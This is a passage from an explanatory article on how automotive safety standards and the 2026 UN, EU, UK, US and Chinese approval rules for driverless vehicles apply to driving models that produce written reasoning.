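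Separate sensors make shared errors less likely. Lidar supplies its own laser light, so it works almost as well in darkness that hides a pedestrian from a camera. But dense fog can weaken both lidar and cameras. Two networks with different cameras can also fail together if the training data for both contained few people in wheelchairs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that driving models built on vision-language models can miss pedestrians or brake for objects that aren't there. A second language model with similar training might make the same mistakes as the first.

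### What the technical standards require

Automotive safety standards don't yet cover planners built on VLAs, as *When and How Severely* (2026) notes. Engineers can still apply the general standards, which deal with different sources of danger.

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, such as a memory error that corrupts the planned path. Engineers list the hazardous events a fault could cause and rate each for how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D has the strictest development and testing requirements. Failing to brake for a pedestrian in a city, with nobody at the wheel, would probably be rated D.

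A language model with billions of learned parameters probably could not meet those requirements itself. But ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between components. The language model could then be developed under ordinary quality control, while a separate collision check meets level D. The standard allows this only if the two are sufficiently independent, so a check that relies on the language model's perception of the road would not qualify.

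ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a model may run as designed and still mistake a crouching child for a rubbish bin. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including in situations they haven't thought of. The standard covers most errors in written reasoning, such as describing a pedestrian who isn't there or naming the wrong cause.

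This work includes stating the conditions in which the car may drive itself. *When and How Severely* tested Alpamayo-R1 on 15,968 combinations of a driving clip and a disturbance, and warns against setting one limit for all manoeuvres. For example, a planner may still respond correctly to high-contrast objects when the image noise is at level 70, but fail at level 30 when it has to squeeze past a parked car, because it needs to locate the lane boundary to within centimetres. The errors in clips where the reasoning changed also fell into six distinct bands of severity, so an average could hide a small group of very bad failures.

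ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to specify what their data must cover, show that it does, test the trained model against its safety requirements and keep monitoring it after release. For a model that learned to explain its decisions, the written labels are part of that data. An assessor could reasonably ask how many of the labels give a wrong cause, and whether those errors changed the driving.

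UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, centers on the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address or justify omitting, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires companies to track measurements after release that could reveal a false claim in the case. For the monitor in the pedestrian example, a useful measurement would be how often the car brakes hard for a person the text never mentioned.

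None of the four forbids a model that writes text, but they give no credit for the text alone. The developer therefore has to define the text's function and show that the text performs it.

### Approval rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement, is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the other countries in the agreement accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement, is a common text, and each country decides how to put it into its own law.

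Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, the secretary of the responsible UN working party, expects it to take effect in January 2027 and knows of a few manufacturers that are ready to apply.

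Both versions require a safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the draft's other main requirements, which cover how the system drives and interacts with users, the company's safety management, testing, and monitoring after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rules don't set a single performance figure for every system to meet. This leaves room for a company to propose a reasoning model, but an assessor has to judge the quality of an argument, which is harder than reading a test score.

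The EU incorporates UN regulations into its system for approving new vehicles (European Commission, 2025). It has also had its own regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first for models built in small numbers. Cars with driver assistance follow different rules. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, these systems assist drivers but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for control.

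Britain is also a party to the 1958 agreement. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national scheme for authorising self-driving vehicles, with the safety of careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. No federal standard tests how well software drives, although NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls, and states can demand permits. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, so it is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the UN text, but it may decline if it explains why in writing. Meanwhile, the government is trying to reduce regulation. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA invited comments in January on which "vestigial"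 vehicle standards no longer serve a useful safety purpose.

China is basing binding national standards on the UN text, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). By late June, the drafting was complete and the standard was going through approval (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026). The standard includes standard test scenarios and measures to teach users not to rely on the system too much.

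Retraining a model can change both what it writes and how it drives, which is a problem under any of these systems. UN guidance from 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends renewed certification for software updates that significantly change certified functions. A company that retrains its model to write better explanations might therefore have to show again that the model brakes for pedestrians.

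### Recorded data and explanations

The UN rules require recorded data, but their published summaries contain no requirement for a car to explain its individual decisions. The summaries of China's standard contain no such requirement either, and neither do the British and American rules described above.

The recorder has to store camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A model that plans ten times a second would make 140 plans in that time. The images would let an investigator check whether a pedestrian was visible, but they wouldn't be enough to replay the plans.

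GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February 2026 proposal by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain on recording "detected objects". Such recording suits a car with a separate perception module. An end-to-end model may have no list of detected objects to record, and a reasoning trace that mentions one pedestrian is a poor substitute for such a list.

GlobalAutoRegs records a separate proposal for the guidance on applying the UN rules. It would have manufacturers explain how they determine that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An engineer can write this explanation of the company's safety target without any text the car produces.

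The American crash-reporting rules also cover supervised Level 2 systems. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) began the process of extending these rules with changes. According to a later notice, the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

In 2022, France's expert at the UN talks called transparency the basis for trust and said it was important to be able to check that AI systems work properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A safety case can meet that concern with tests and records, without written reasoning from the car. When the drafts passed an earlier stage in January 2026, China's representative welcomed them but thought they needed more work, GlobalAutoRegs reports. OICA, the international carmakers' association, welcomed them as a basis for certification.

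Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, also welcomed the rules and described them as technology-neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Neutrality means that a reasoning model has to meet the same requirements as a model that writes nothing. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, was more cautious. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), he called the rules the beginning of a framework that will need refining, not a final validation of the technology.

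The developers' case for written reasoning goes further than the UN rules do. NVIDIA says software can check the text while the car is moving, and the Virginia researchers agree that it can help find dangerous plans. But their results support using it alongside other safeguards, and the UN rules make each company responsible for proving that its own combination works.

The rules may become more specific about such models. The UN group that maintains them is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems on the agenda. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.
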